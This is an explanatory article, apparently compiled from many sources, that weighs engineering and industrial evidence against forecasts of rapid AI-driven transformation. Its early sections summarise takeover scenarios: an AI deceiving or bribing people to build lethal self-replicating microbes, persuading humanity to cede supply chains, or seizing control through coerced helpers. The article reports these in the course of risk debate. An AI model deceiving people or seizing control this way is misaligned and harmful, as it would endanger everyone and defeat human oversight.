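# Industrial and engineering practice as a test of claims about AI-driven technological transformation

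## What is the engineering objection to forecasts of AI transformation?

The engineering objection is a group of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would change the physical world more slowly than some forecasters expect. These forecasters think that once AI systems outthink people, radically new machines, weapons and industries will follow within months or a few years, and that the result could be an unrecognisable economy or the death of everyone alive. Critics reply that thinking alone cannot produce a physical technology. Someone has to test a design, learn why it fails, build the equipment to make it in quantity and keep that equipment running. Engineers use the term "scale-up" for taking a process that works in a laboratory to commercial volume, usually by way of a pilot plant and a demonstration plant.

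A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion would be rapid growth in AI capability from AI doing AI research, with each generation designing a better one. An industrial explosion would be rapid growth in physical production from automated factories and robots building more of themselves. An intelligence explosion could in principle happen inside existing data centres, without new mines or factories, so AI capability could advance well ahead of industry. The engineering objection applies most strongly to the next step, turning ideas into working hardware.

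As of late 2026, AI does a great deal of the first kind of work and little of the second. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says AI now writes more or less all the code at many companies, though people still decide what to build and check the result. Manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra conceded in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), that these are "not very useful right now".

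### The forecasts under attack

Belief in a "fast takeoff" is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety advocates, the blogger Noah Smith notes in his introduction to a sceptical reply, Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the online forum LessWrong and an outspoken proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone, gave a vivid version in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) In his scenario, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", artificial microbes that copy themselves using sunlight and elements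 from the air. The microbes spread around the world on high-altitude winds, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment.

Such microbes would be a form of molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build structures by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound on what a powerful mind could do, so a flaw in this particular plan would not refute him. He gives no explicit timetable, but the attack has to come as a surprise, which leaves little room for a long series of failed prototypes.

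Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent things radically faster than people can. After a year or two, they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology", she says in a passage quoted by the research group Epoch AI in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). She counts that year or two from when the population is already at work, not from the first AI that can do a person's job. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, she gave a looser forecast, that there is a pretty good chance the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

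Epoch AI divides the reasoning behind these forecasts into two claims: that automating AI research makes the AIs improve very quickly, and that a large enough workforce of such AIs can then build almost anything in a couple of years. Epoch AI considers the first claim quite plausible but finds hardly any research on the second. Many people have estimated how capable AIs might become, but almost nobody has estimated how long a given number of AIs, with a given speed and given physical tools, would need to build a particular technology.

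Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs an industrial start-up, also disputes that AI would improve so quickly. In a podcast reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), he says that when he ran research at OpenAI in 2024, the supply of chips limited the work, not the supply of researchers. He estimates that AI developers now use their chips at about 35% of the best possible efficiency for making new discoveries. Fully automating the researchers might raise that to 90%, a large gain that can happen only once. After that, if he is right, even the intelligence explosion could go no faster than the supply of new chips allows. Epoch AI has looked at the same kind of bottleneck and does not think it is clearly strong enough to prevent very fast improvement.

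### Sokolsky's argument from the history of invention

Two texts set out the objection most fully. The first is Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong within weeks of "AGI Ruin". Sokolsky identifies an unstated premise in Yudkowsky's argument, that the AI designs everything from data people already have and that its designs work without the trial and error human inventors go through.

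To estimate how long the trial and error takes, Sokolsky compares two sets of cases. Some projects went astonishingly fast. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. These teams, however, had decades of earlier work to build on. Technologies that started from almost nothing took far longer:

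| Technology | Interval, as Sokolsky counts it | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Start of the Wright brothers' work to the first mass-manufactured aeroplane | 27 |
| Submarine | Proof of concept to the first sinking of a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass manufacture | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental device to useful commercial lamp | at least 30 |

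Sokolsky puts self-replicating nanomachines in the same category as the Wright brothers' work on flight. An AI would think faster than people, never sleep and coordinate better than any human team, but it would need people to run its experiments until it had machines of its own. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

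That number is the weakest part of the post because it depends heavily on where each interval starts and stops. The combatants of the First World War built tens of thousands of aircraft years before Sokolsky's date for mass manufacture, and the bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. One reader replied that submarines took so long partly because few people were trying to build them. The mRNA vaccine appears in both sets of cases, at 45 days and at 36 years. This is probably the most useful part of the comparison, because it shows that the same technology develops slowly while its foundations are missing and quickly once they exist. How long an AI would need therefore depends on how much of the foundation for a given weapon or machine already exists, which can't be determined from an average over past inventions.

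Sokolsky also cites the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has risen 18-fold since 1971. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because a vast population of AIs would supply plenty of research effort. The rising requirement would slow them only where that effort includes laboratories, materials and waiting.

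The post is stronger on supply chains. Making even a pencil requires saws, railways, graphite from Sri Lanka and rubber from Indonesia, and Sokolsky estimates that tens of millions of people contribute to the process. An AI that intends to outlast humanity has to replace those workers before killing them. It also can't simply take over existing factories. Sokolsky takes this point from a LessWrong commenter, who explains that even highly automated plants make a fixed set of products, need physical changes to make anything else, and depend on people to load materials and finish the goods.

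An AI that did not aim to survive would have quicker options, such as tricking a government into nuclear war or designing a lethal virus. Sokolsky answers that such attacks are either already within human reach or would take decades to develop. But, as one of Sokolsky's readers pointed out, if people can already do something catastrophic and mostly choose not to, a capable new actor that wants to do it adds a real danger.

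### Dullien's argument from practice

The other text is Thomas Dullien's *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024), which appeared on his blog on 10 July 2024. The post circulates without a clear byline, but Dullien's own website lists it among his writings. Dullien is a mathematician and security researcher. He founded the software-analysis firm zynamics, which Google bought in 2011, and later worked in Google's Project Zero, a team that does computer security research. He takes aim at a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky told the story of the diamondoid bacteria again. His arguments are these:

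- Human writing contains a great many falsehoods that only practice exposes. Probability textbooks are full of biased coins, yet when Dullien and a fellow mathematician set about some coins with pliers and tape, they found it very hard to produce even a reliable 52:48 bias.
- People rarely write down practical knowledge, which is why trades rely on apprenticeship and why, he thinks, stolen documents have not taught China to make the most advanced chips.
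- New technology requires experiments, because simulations get important details wrong, as with the force of a crosswind on a train.
- Many physical and chemical processes resist hurrying: a wafer of chips takes five to eight weeks or longer to make.
- Success at the board game Go proves little, because Go has fixed, known rules and a computer can play out future games cheaply.
- Intelligence without hands achieves little. If bigger brains are all it takes, Dullien asks, how soon could a sperm whale with a keyboard and all of human writing devise and carry out a plot to kill everyone?
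- Computing, storing and acquiring information all have costs, and no mind can escape the laws of thermodynamics.
- A conflict offers no useful move without risk, so an AI at war with humanity would have to gamble on poor data, and people would notice something before the end.
- A model that learns by predicting the next word would cope badly with scientific revolutions, which change the language scientists use.

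The arguments vary in quality. The one about scientific revolutions has little to do with engineering, and it applies only to systems that learn by imitating text, whereas developers now also train models on whether their attempts at a task succeed. The whale is a poor test because whales can't persuade people to act for them, while Yudkowsky's AI hires people to do its physical work. The coin is a better example, since anyone can repeat it. Dullien's own remedy is to give the AI sensors and let it run real experiments. The coin is therefore evidence that experiments are necessary, but not of how many an AI would need or how long they would take. Dullien, unlike Sokolsky, does not offer a figure.

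### Four claims that need separate evidence

The engineering objection includes up to four claims: that inventions need experiments, that production takes time to scale, that delay gives people time to react, and that delay makes catastrophe unlikely. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the next.

Most people in the dispute accept that inventions need some experiments, but they disagree about how many. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, distinguishes an AI clever enough to get nanotechnology right in one attempt from an AI that would get there "eventually with a lot of trial and error". Which comes first depends on the difficulty of the field as well as on the AI, and Quinn complains that philosophers of science have done little to measure that difficulty. It is also unclear how fast an AI could experiment. One of Sokolsky's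 readers agreed that an AI would need much trial and error to develop a major new technology, but doubted that it would have to go as slowly as people do. Having to work in secret might slow it badly, but with willing human helpers it could probably go much faster than the usual pace.

A design can work perfectly and still take years to make in quantity, so evidence that production takes time to scale has to come from factories. Lee's example is a sidewalk delivery robot that worked well six years ago and still has not spread everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot as capable as a person to a fleet of 100 million to a billion of them. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs are capable enough. She argues that the companies are already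 automating as hard as they can and could take over their suppliers' work. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without any people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. The argument about scaling production would not apply to a weapon that copies itself, such as a lethal virus, which might take years of experiments to design but need no factory to spread.

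Time to react helps only if people see a reason to use it. Dullien assumes that they would, because a risky campaign against humanity would leave traces. In Sokolsky's own forecast, by contrast, AGI arrives around 2040 and behaves well for a few years, and people mock the researchers who warned about it. Over the next three decades or more, the AI persuades humanity to let it run the world's supply chains, supposedly to raise living standards. People have time to react but help the AI instead, because the build-up looks like ordinary investment. Evidence on this claim would have to come from how governments and companies treat profitable automation and ambiguous warnings, and the failure rate of chemical plants has no bearing on it.

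Sokolsky, who wrote one of the best-known statements of the objection, also forecasts that the AI will kill everyone, some time in the 2070s or later, and so does not believe that delay makes catastrophe unlikely. Anyone who argues that delay brings safety has to show that people will use the extra years to make AI trustworthy, or will keep the power to switch it off. A slower AI could still be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that systems no cleverer than people could still come to outnumber them and command more resources. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take control while people still did essential physical work for them. She guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people to keep it going. If automation cut that to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough.

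## Why does experience with software mislead people about hardware?

Critics who raise the engineering objection argue that many people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years learned how technology behaves from software, which is an unusual technology. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) quotes Bill Gates as calling everyone "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Explaining why people believe a forecast can't show that it is wrong, and Cotra, for one, has explicitly considered physical bottlenecks. The argument is useful because it points to specific differences between software and hardware.

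### The cost of one more unit

Suppose a company spends F on developing a product and then makes n units at a marginal cost of c each. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit after the company has paid the fixed cost of development. The average cost of a unit is then:

F/n + c

Take an app and a robot that each cost $10 million to develop. Delivering another copy of the app costs one cent, while another robot costs $20,000 in parts, labour and factory time.

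| Units made | Average cost of the app | Average cost of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000.01 | $30,000.00 |
| 1 million | $10.01 | $20,010.00 |
| 100 million | $0.11 | $20,000.10 |

Growing from a thousand units to a million cuts the app's average cost by 99.9% and the robot's by a third, because a million copies of the app cost only $10,000 to deliver while a million robots cost $20 billion to build. Beyond a million units, the robot company has almost nothing left to gain from spreading its development cost.

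The formula also assumes that a company can choose n freely. For the app this is nearly true, because a successful program spreads over networks and phones that people already have. The robot company has to build factories first. If one factory makes 50,000 robots a year, making a million would take one factory 20 years, or 20 factories one year. The factories also need machine tools, and the companies that make those tools have limited capacity.

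Software companies can also recover easily from mistakes. A team can run thousands of automated tests on a program in an afternoon, release it to one user in a hundred and restore the old version if something breaks. *When Bits Hit Atoms*, a short essay on AI and the physical world, points out that physical systems can't be reset this way. A carmaker with a faulty brake part has to recall the cars, and each failed prototype uses up materials and time. The essay suggests that AI researchers might overlook this because they have concentrated on problems that clever algorithms and diligent coding can solve. The field's rapid progress therefore comes disproportionately from such problems.

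Every copy of a program is identical, but manufactured units vary with the materials, the machine settings and the people on shift, and they wear out. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024), a study of US economic growth, uses depreciation rates from 2.6% a year for buildings and other structures to 31.5% for computers. At the higher rate, a stock of computers loses about two-thirds of its value in three years, through obsolescence as well as wear, so its owner has to keep buying machines to maintain that value.

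### How hardware gets cheaper

The marginal cost of hardware does fall with practice. The experience curve, also known as Wright's law, is the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C(x) = C(1)x^(-b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of the xth unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, 2^(-b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings multiply the cost by 0.8^10, so the 1,024th unit costs about 11% as much as the first.

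The 20% figure comes from aircraft. The fourth plane needed 80% as much direct labour as the second, and the eighth 80% as much as the fourth (Hirschmann, 1964, *Profit from the Learning Curve*). The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published the relationship in 1936. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that his claim concerned one model of aeroplane made in one plant, and was much narrower than the law that now carries his name. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Wright was also careful not to call the result a learning curve, and offered three possible explanations for it.

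If the thousandth robot costs $20,000 and the 20% rate holds, the millionth will cost about $2,100, which is still some 200,000 times as much as another copy of the app. Each doubling requires the company to make as many units as it has already made, so costs keep falling quickly only while production grows exponentially.

Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law on 62 technologies by using data up to some past date to forecast later costs. Wright's law made the best forecasts, slightly ahead of a generalised Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. They conclude, contrary to Gates, that information technology improves in the same way as other technologies, only faster.

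Much of the difference in speed comes from how fast production grows. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated experience curves for 51 products. Converted into percentages and doubling times, their estimates for seven of them are:

| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Years for cumulative production to double | Fall in cost per year |
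|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 1.2 | 39% |
| DRAM memory chips | 38% | 1.1 | 36% |
| Ammonia | 40% | 6.8 | 7% |
| Ethylene | 31% | 6.1 | 6% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.2 | 11% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 7.5 | 2% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 1.9 | 4% |

Ammonia and transistors became cheaper by similar percentages with each doubling of cumulative production. Transistors became cheaper far faster because their makers reached each doubling in about 14 months, while ammonia producers took almost seven years.

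This changes the meaning of the slow rates of improvement that critics often cite. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil calculates that most gains outside microchips run at 1.5 to 3% a year. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. These industries' output grew fairly slowly. If anyone could build an automated industry that doubled its output every year, these rates would be a poor guide to its progress. Slow output growth is a weaker explanation for Smil's figures on travel. The speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, but has barely changed since, even though manufacturers have built many more airliners.

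Experience curves can overstate how reliably costs fall as production grows. Lafond and colleagues had to infer how much each industry had produced before its records began, and their correction steepens the curve for slow-growing products, so ammonia's 40% may be too high. They also drew most of their data from published experience curves and kept only technologies with a significant rate of improvement. Our World in Data holds that most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not follow Wright's law. *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* notes that nuclear power in the United States has become more expensive in recent decades. Even a steep curve can flatten. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that the costs of solar and onshore wind power have begun to stabilise, although the installed cost of large batteries fell by almost 30% in 2025 alone.

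It is also unclear how much production causes the fall in cost. Lower costs can themselves increase production, because cheaper goods attract more buyers. Our World in Data cites wartime weapons production, where the war created the demand, as evidence that experience pushed prices down. In most peacetime data, production and cost both change exponentially, which makes Wright's law almost impossible to distinguish from a trend over time. If costs mainly follow time, a sudden burst of automated production would lower hardware costs much less than Wright's law predicts.

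### What it costs to run an AI

AI does not fit the software side of the comparison very well. An ordinary app costs almost nothing to run for one more user, but an AI model needs chips and power for every answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Some of this expense presumably came from training new models, which belongs in F, and some from serving customers, which belongs in c.

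More users also require more capacity, which someone has to build first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. A forecast of billions of AI workers is therefore partly a forecast of data centre construction.

Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing language models need for a given task has halved about every eight months since 2012. Another AI worker costs much more than another copy of an app, but its cost is falling faster than that of almost any physical product.

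### Skills that robots can copy

Physical work also has a software component. Every apprentice welder has to learn what the master already knows, but once one robot has learned to weld, its owner can copy the skill to every compatible robot as a file. The owner then pays for learning once, as part of F, and spreads that cost over the whole fleet, while c covers only each robot's body and upkeep.

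*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measured the benefit of sharing experience in a project with 96 real robots. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026), the robots learned mainly from one another's successes instead of from human demonstrations. The researchers gave two robots 60 attempts each at several household tasks. On a phone-charging task, the pair succeeded in 16% of attempts after ordinary fine-tuning, 40% with the shared experience of two robots, 90% with that of four, and 97.5% with that of sixteen. The gains eventually level off. On a stool-assembly task, doubling the number of robots from 16 to 32 raised success only from 92.5% to 93.3%.

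The two robots performed differently after training with a rival method that used eight robots. One completed the phone-charging task 43 times out of 60 and the other 28. With the shared experience of sixteen robots, they scored 58 and 59. Sharing experience among many robots may therefore make a skill less sensitive to differences between individual machines, which would remove one of the obstacles to copying it.

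Other developers are reducing the effort that initial learning takes. According to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA presented a robot model in November 2026 that learns a task from five demonstrations and is meant for several types of body. Robots can also practice in simulation. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) reports that the company Skild AI taught robots to play soccer with drills based on human movement, followed by more than 140 years of simulated play.

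All of this makes skills easier to produce, but using them still requires robots. Manufacturers shipped just over 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to industry figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026). If someone perfected every manual skill tomorrow and copied it to all of those robots, the world would gain the equivalent of a small town's workforce, or a few small towns' if the robots worked around the clock. Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years between a capable humanoid and a very large fleet is an estimate of how long it will take to build the robots.

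### When software can stand in for hardware

Growiec and colleagues provide a framework for working out how much software can achieve with a limited stock of machines. In their model, hardware (X) includes everything that performs physical action, such as human muscles, machines and computers as physical objects. Software (S) includes everything that supplies instructions, from human thought to computer programs. Output is a function of the two, Y = F(X, S), and is zero if either is missing.

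A robot's body belongs to X and its welding skill to S. The body can replace a welder's muscles and the skill can replace a welder's know-how, but the body and the skill cannot replace each other. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output however abundant the other becomes.

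Growiec and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software at 0.83 for the United States between 1968 and 2019, which makes the two complements. They chose this value so that their model would roughly reproduce growth and wages, and did not measure it directly. They set the elasticity between human thought and digital software at 0.36, which makes these complements too, but they expect that to change. If a computer can do the first step of a task and only a person can do the second, a better program makes the person more useful, but once a computer can do both steps, the program replaces the person.

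If computers can eventually do every essential step, hardware, especially computing hardware, will limit growth instead of human thought. The economy could then grow as fast as the stock of computing, which Growiec and colleagues estimate grows 20 to 30% a year, compared with 2 to 3% for world output in the past. If some essential step always needs a person, they expect growth to stay near its present rate or slow down.

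How tightly hardware would limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software. In their formula, unlimited software combined with the average hardware stock of 1968 to 2019 would multiply output about 61 times at an elasticity of 0.83. With the other values unchanged, an elasticity of 0.6, the usual estimate for capital and labour, would reduce that to about 3.4 times. No economy has come close to either ceiling, so past data can't show which is closer to the truth.

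The model also leaves out much of what engineers worry about. In it, raw materials and energy never run short, and machines are interchangeable capital, although a plant designed to make cars cannot simply start making robots. The 20 to 30% growth rate comes from decades in which chipmakers were a small part of the world economy and could draw on the rest of it for power, metals and equipment. If the whole economy grew at that rate, mines, power stations and machine-tool factories would have to expand almost as fast as data centres.

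## Why do processes that work in a laboratory fail in a factory?

Companies can expand an industry most easily by copying plants that already run, but a new process has no plant to copy. A vessel 10,000 times the size of a laboratory flask behaves differently from 10,000 flasks, because heat, mixing and gas supply change by different amounts as size increases. Problems that develop as a plant runs, such as corrosion and the build-up of impurities, rarely appear in short experiments.

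### Heat

Most chemical reactions give out heat, which in a simple vessel escapes through the wall. If an engineer enlarges a 1-litre vessel to 10,000 litres and keeps its shape, every length grows by a factor of about 21.5, the cube root of 10,000. The wall area grows by a factor of about 464, the square of that number, but the volume of liquid grows by a factor of 10,000. Each litre therefore has about 21.5 times less wall through which to lose its heat.

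When the temperature is steady, the reaction produces heat as fast as the wall removes it:

qV = UAΔT

Here q is the heat each litre produces per second, V is the volume, U measures how easily heat crosses the wall, A is the wall's area, and ΔT is the temperature difference between the contents and the coolant. If q and U stay the same, ΔT has to grow 21.5-fold. A flask at 60°C might need coolant at 40°C, a difference of 20 degrees. The large vessel would then need a difference of about 430 degrees, which would require coolant at −370°C, below absolute zero.

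The engineer has to change the process instead. Adding one ingredient gradually spreads out the heat, but a one-hour reaction would then take most of a day, and some products break down in that time. Cooling coils or an external heat exchanger add surface area, but they cost extra and create more places for deposits to form. If the cooling can't remove heat fast enough, the liquid warms up, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. Willmot's *Safety by Design* attributes most of the risks of scale-up to changes in heat loss. Baumann's *Scale-Up of a Batch Reactor* (2013) provides a simulation in which the peak temperature rises as the user enlarges a reactor without changing its proportions.

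Companies accept this because large vessels cost less per litre of capacity. Humbird (2021), in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, estimates that a sterile 1,000-litre tank costs $774,000 installed and a 20,000-litre tank about twice as much, $1.5 million.

### Mixing and gas supply

Humbird also gives a formula for how long a stirred tank takes to blend its contents. For tanks of the same shape, it reduces to:

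mixing time ∝ L^(2/3) / (P/V)^(1/3)

L is the tank's diameter and P/V is the stirring power per litre. At the same power per litre, the 10,000-litre tank takes 7.7 times as long to mix as the 1-litre one. If the reaction is faster than the mixing, an ingredient reacts near its inlet pipe, while it is still too concentrated, and forms unwanted by-products. *Mixing Considerations in Chemical Reactor Scale-Up* (Fiore, Spann and Elabbasi, 2019) treats mixing as an influence on both yield and selectivity, the share of the converted material that ends up as the desired product.

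Stirring harder helps, but it has other effects. The standard formulas for turbulent stirring give these changes for a 10,000-fold enlargement:

| What the engineer keeps constant | Power per litre | Speed of the stirrer's tips | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per litre | same | 2.8 times higher | 7.7 times longer |
| Mixing time | 464 times higher | 21.5 times higher | same |
| Speed of the stirrer's tips | 21.5 times lower | same | 21.5 times longer |

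*How to Successfully Scale-up Batch Reactors* bases scale-up on similarity between the small vessel and the large one in shape, flow, forces, chemistry and temperature. Ideally, the vessels would match in all five. But the quantities involved depend on different powers of the vessel's size, so keeping one constant changes the others. The engineer has to decide which matters most for a given product, and the laboratory results may not make that clear.

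Companies that grow yeast, bacteria or animal cells in tanks called fermenters must also supply oxygen, which dissolves poorly in water. They bubble gas through the liquid and stir it to break up the bubbles. In the formula Humbird uses, doubling the stirring power speeds up oxygen transfer by only about 38%. Stirring harder also shrinks the smallest eddies in the liquid, and once these are about the size of a cell, they can tear animal cells, which have no rigid wall.

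Bubbles also carry away the carbon dioxide that the cells produce. Humbird caps the upward flow of gas at 0.6 centimetres per second to protect the cells. At that speed, a tank 21.5 times taller gets 21.5 times less gas per litre. The operator can supply enough oxygen by using nearly pure oxygen instead of air, but the carbon dioxide still accumulates.

### Problems that take time to appear

A chemist usually starts each experiment with fresh solvent, but a factory has to recover and reuse it to keep costs down. Suppose each pass through the reactor adds 0.1% of an impurity that the recovery step can't remove, and the plant replaces 1% of its solvent after each pass. The solvent will contain about 1% impurity after ten passes and 6% after a hundred, and will eventually settle at 10%, a hundred times the level in the chemist's flask. A compound that was harmless in trace amounts might ruin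 a catalyst or spoil the product at that concentration.

Engineers can predict this build-up of impurities with a heat and mass balance, the equations for the energy and material entering and leaving each step of a plant. But they can include only the impurities they know about. The surest way to find the others is to run the whole loop long enough for them to accumulate.

Corrosion is just as easy to miss. Laboratory glass resists most chemicals, but factories mostly use steel. A steel wall that loses half a millimetre a year will lose about a hundredth of a millimetre in a week-long trial, which nobody would notice. In six years it will lose three millimetres, which might be half its thickness.

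Solids can also cause problems. The Royal Society of Chemistry points out that crystals that are too fine can block filters, and crystal size depends on cooling and stirring, which both change with scale. A chemist can clear a blockage with a spatula, but a blocked pipe in a factory can stop every step before and after it.

A commercial plant needs far more reliable equipment than an experiment does. Suppose a plant has ten steps in a row, with no storage between them, and each works 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole plant runs about 82% of the time. If each step works 95% of the time, which would be adequate in a laboratory, the plant runs only about 60% of the time.

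### What the intermediate plants are for

Companies build pilot and demonstration plants to find these problems before they pay for a full-sized plant. The sizes vary by industry and some projects combine or skip stages, but the usual division of labour is:

| Plant | What it finds out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whether the reaction works, how fast it goes and how much heat it gives out | Effects of size, impure raw materials and long runs |
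| Pilot | How the process behaves with recycled streams, industrial metals and real raw materials | How full-sized machines handle solids, and how often they break |
| Demonstration | Whether industrial equipment can run as a connected whole for weeks or months | Bottlenecks at full flow, and the true cost of production |
| Commercial | Whether the plant can reach its design capacity, the output it was designed to produce, at a profit | |

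A pilot plant is run mainly for measurements rather than for goods or profit. Its results are useful only if it runs under the conditions the factory will face. If it uses hand-picked raw materials or a different catalyst, engineers won't learn how the process works with the factory's own until the next stage.

### KiOR

KiOR, an American company founded in 2007, tried to turn wood chips into petrol and diesel. It adapted catalytic cracking, which oil refineries had used for decades. A small pilot unit and a larger demonstration unit near Houston both made oil from wood. When KiOR sold shares to the public in June 2011, it told investors that the demonstration unit had yielded 67 gallons of fuel per dry ton of wood.

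The US financial regulator, the SEC (2016), later alleged that this figure depended on technology KiOR had not finished developing. KiOR had tested an off-the-shelf catalyst but planned to use its own in production. It assumed a catalyst replacement rate of 0.83%, although the rate calculated in some internal documents was 7% for the demonstration unit. It also assumed it would recover nearly all the hydrocarbons, when by some estimates 10 to 30% were escaping during separation. Without these assumptions, typical yields were 44 to 55 gallons. KiOR's chief executive, Fred Cannon, settled for a $100,000 penalty, according to NYU Law, so the allegations against him never went to trial.

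KiOR built its commercial plant in a former paper mill in Columbus, Mississippi. It was a pioneer plant, the first to use its process commercially, and such plants often fall short of their estimates. The Columbus plant was designed to take in 500 tons of dry wood a day, and KiOR (2013) gave its capacity as 13 million gallons of fuel a year. Those figures imply a yield of about 71 gallons a ton if the plant ran every day of the year. At the start of 2013, managers forecast that it would produce 3 to 5 million gallons that year, but it produced 894,000.

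Low yield alone doesn't explain why Columbus produced so little. *A Biofuel Dream Gone Bad* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reports that Cannon put the yield in the low 30s of gallons per ton. At 30 gallons a ton and full intake, the plant would still have made about 5.5 million gallons in a year. The 894,000 gallons it made required only about 30,000 tons of wood, or 60 days' supply at the planned rate. Some of this shortfall was normal for a first year, since the plant made its first shipment in March. But the conveyor that delivered the wood chips often broke down, and a tar-like substance jammed the cleaning systems. KiOR's *Form 10-K* (2014) attributes the failure to reach steady operation to structural bottlenecks, mechanical problems and the catalyst's performance.

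KiOR's demonstration unit in Houston may have given enough warning of the plant's problems. *Berry et al v. Cannon et al* (Rosenthal, 2016) summarises investors' allegations that KiOR's co-founder, Paul O'Connor, reviewed the plant in early 2014 and concluded that its main problems had already been visible in Houston. If so, KiOR's managers had the experimental results they needed and went ahead anyway. An AI that interpreted such results more honestly could avoid that mistake, but it would still need a demonstration unit to produce them.

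Money and management also contributed. Fehrenbacher describes a staff with many laboratory researchers and few people who had run energy plants, a worsening climate for green investment and a steep fall in oil prices. The fall in oil prices cannot explain the poor output, because it came in the second half of 2014, after Columbus had stopped production. KiOR could not pay for all the repairs it had planned, which it believed would bring the plant up to its targets, so nobody found out whether they would have worked. The company went bankrupt in November 2014, having spent more than $600 million and earned $2.3 million in revenue.

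KiOR fell short of its own forecasts, but its record was not poor for its industry. Fehrenbacher notes that almost no other American company had made close to a million gallons of such fuel in a year. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency predicted 3 billion gallons for 2015, but the whole country produced fewer than 2 million.

### Cultured meat

Cultured meat is animal cells grown in tanks instead of in an animal. Drug companies already grow mammalian cells in tanks of up to about 20,000 litres, but they sell tiny quantities of very expensive proteins that the cells make. Humbird asked what it would cost to grow the cells themselves as food.

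Humbird's model begins with cells that double once a day. In a 20,000-litre tank, ordinary cells double twice before their own ammonia slows their growth, at only 7 grams of cells per litre. He therefore assumes that developers will breed or engineer much more efficient cells, which reach 110 grams per litre. In larger tanks, carbon dioxide limits the cells to a lower density. The most economical tank in his model holds 50,000 litres, because beyond that size the lower density outweighs the savings on equipment.

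A plant with 24 tanks of 20,000 litres would cost $328 million and produce 6,800 tonnes of cultured meat a year at $37 a kilogram. Humbird considers $25 a kilogram the most that production could cost if the meat is to be affordable as an occasional food, at about $50 a kilogram in a supermarket. About $12 of the $37 pays for the plant and its upkeep, while $19 pays for amino acids, the building blocks of protein, so the price of ingredients is a bigger obstacle than the physics of large tanks. Amino acids made from soybeans could bring the total down to $22, but in 2021 nobody had a version that cells could live on without supplements. Ingredients would also become cheaper if the industry bought them in enormous quantities, but it would first need to sell a great deal of meat.

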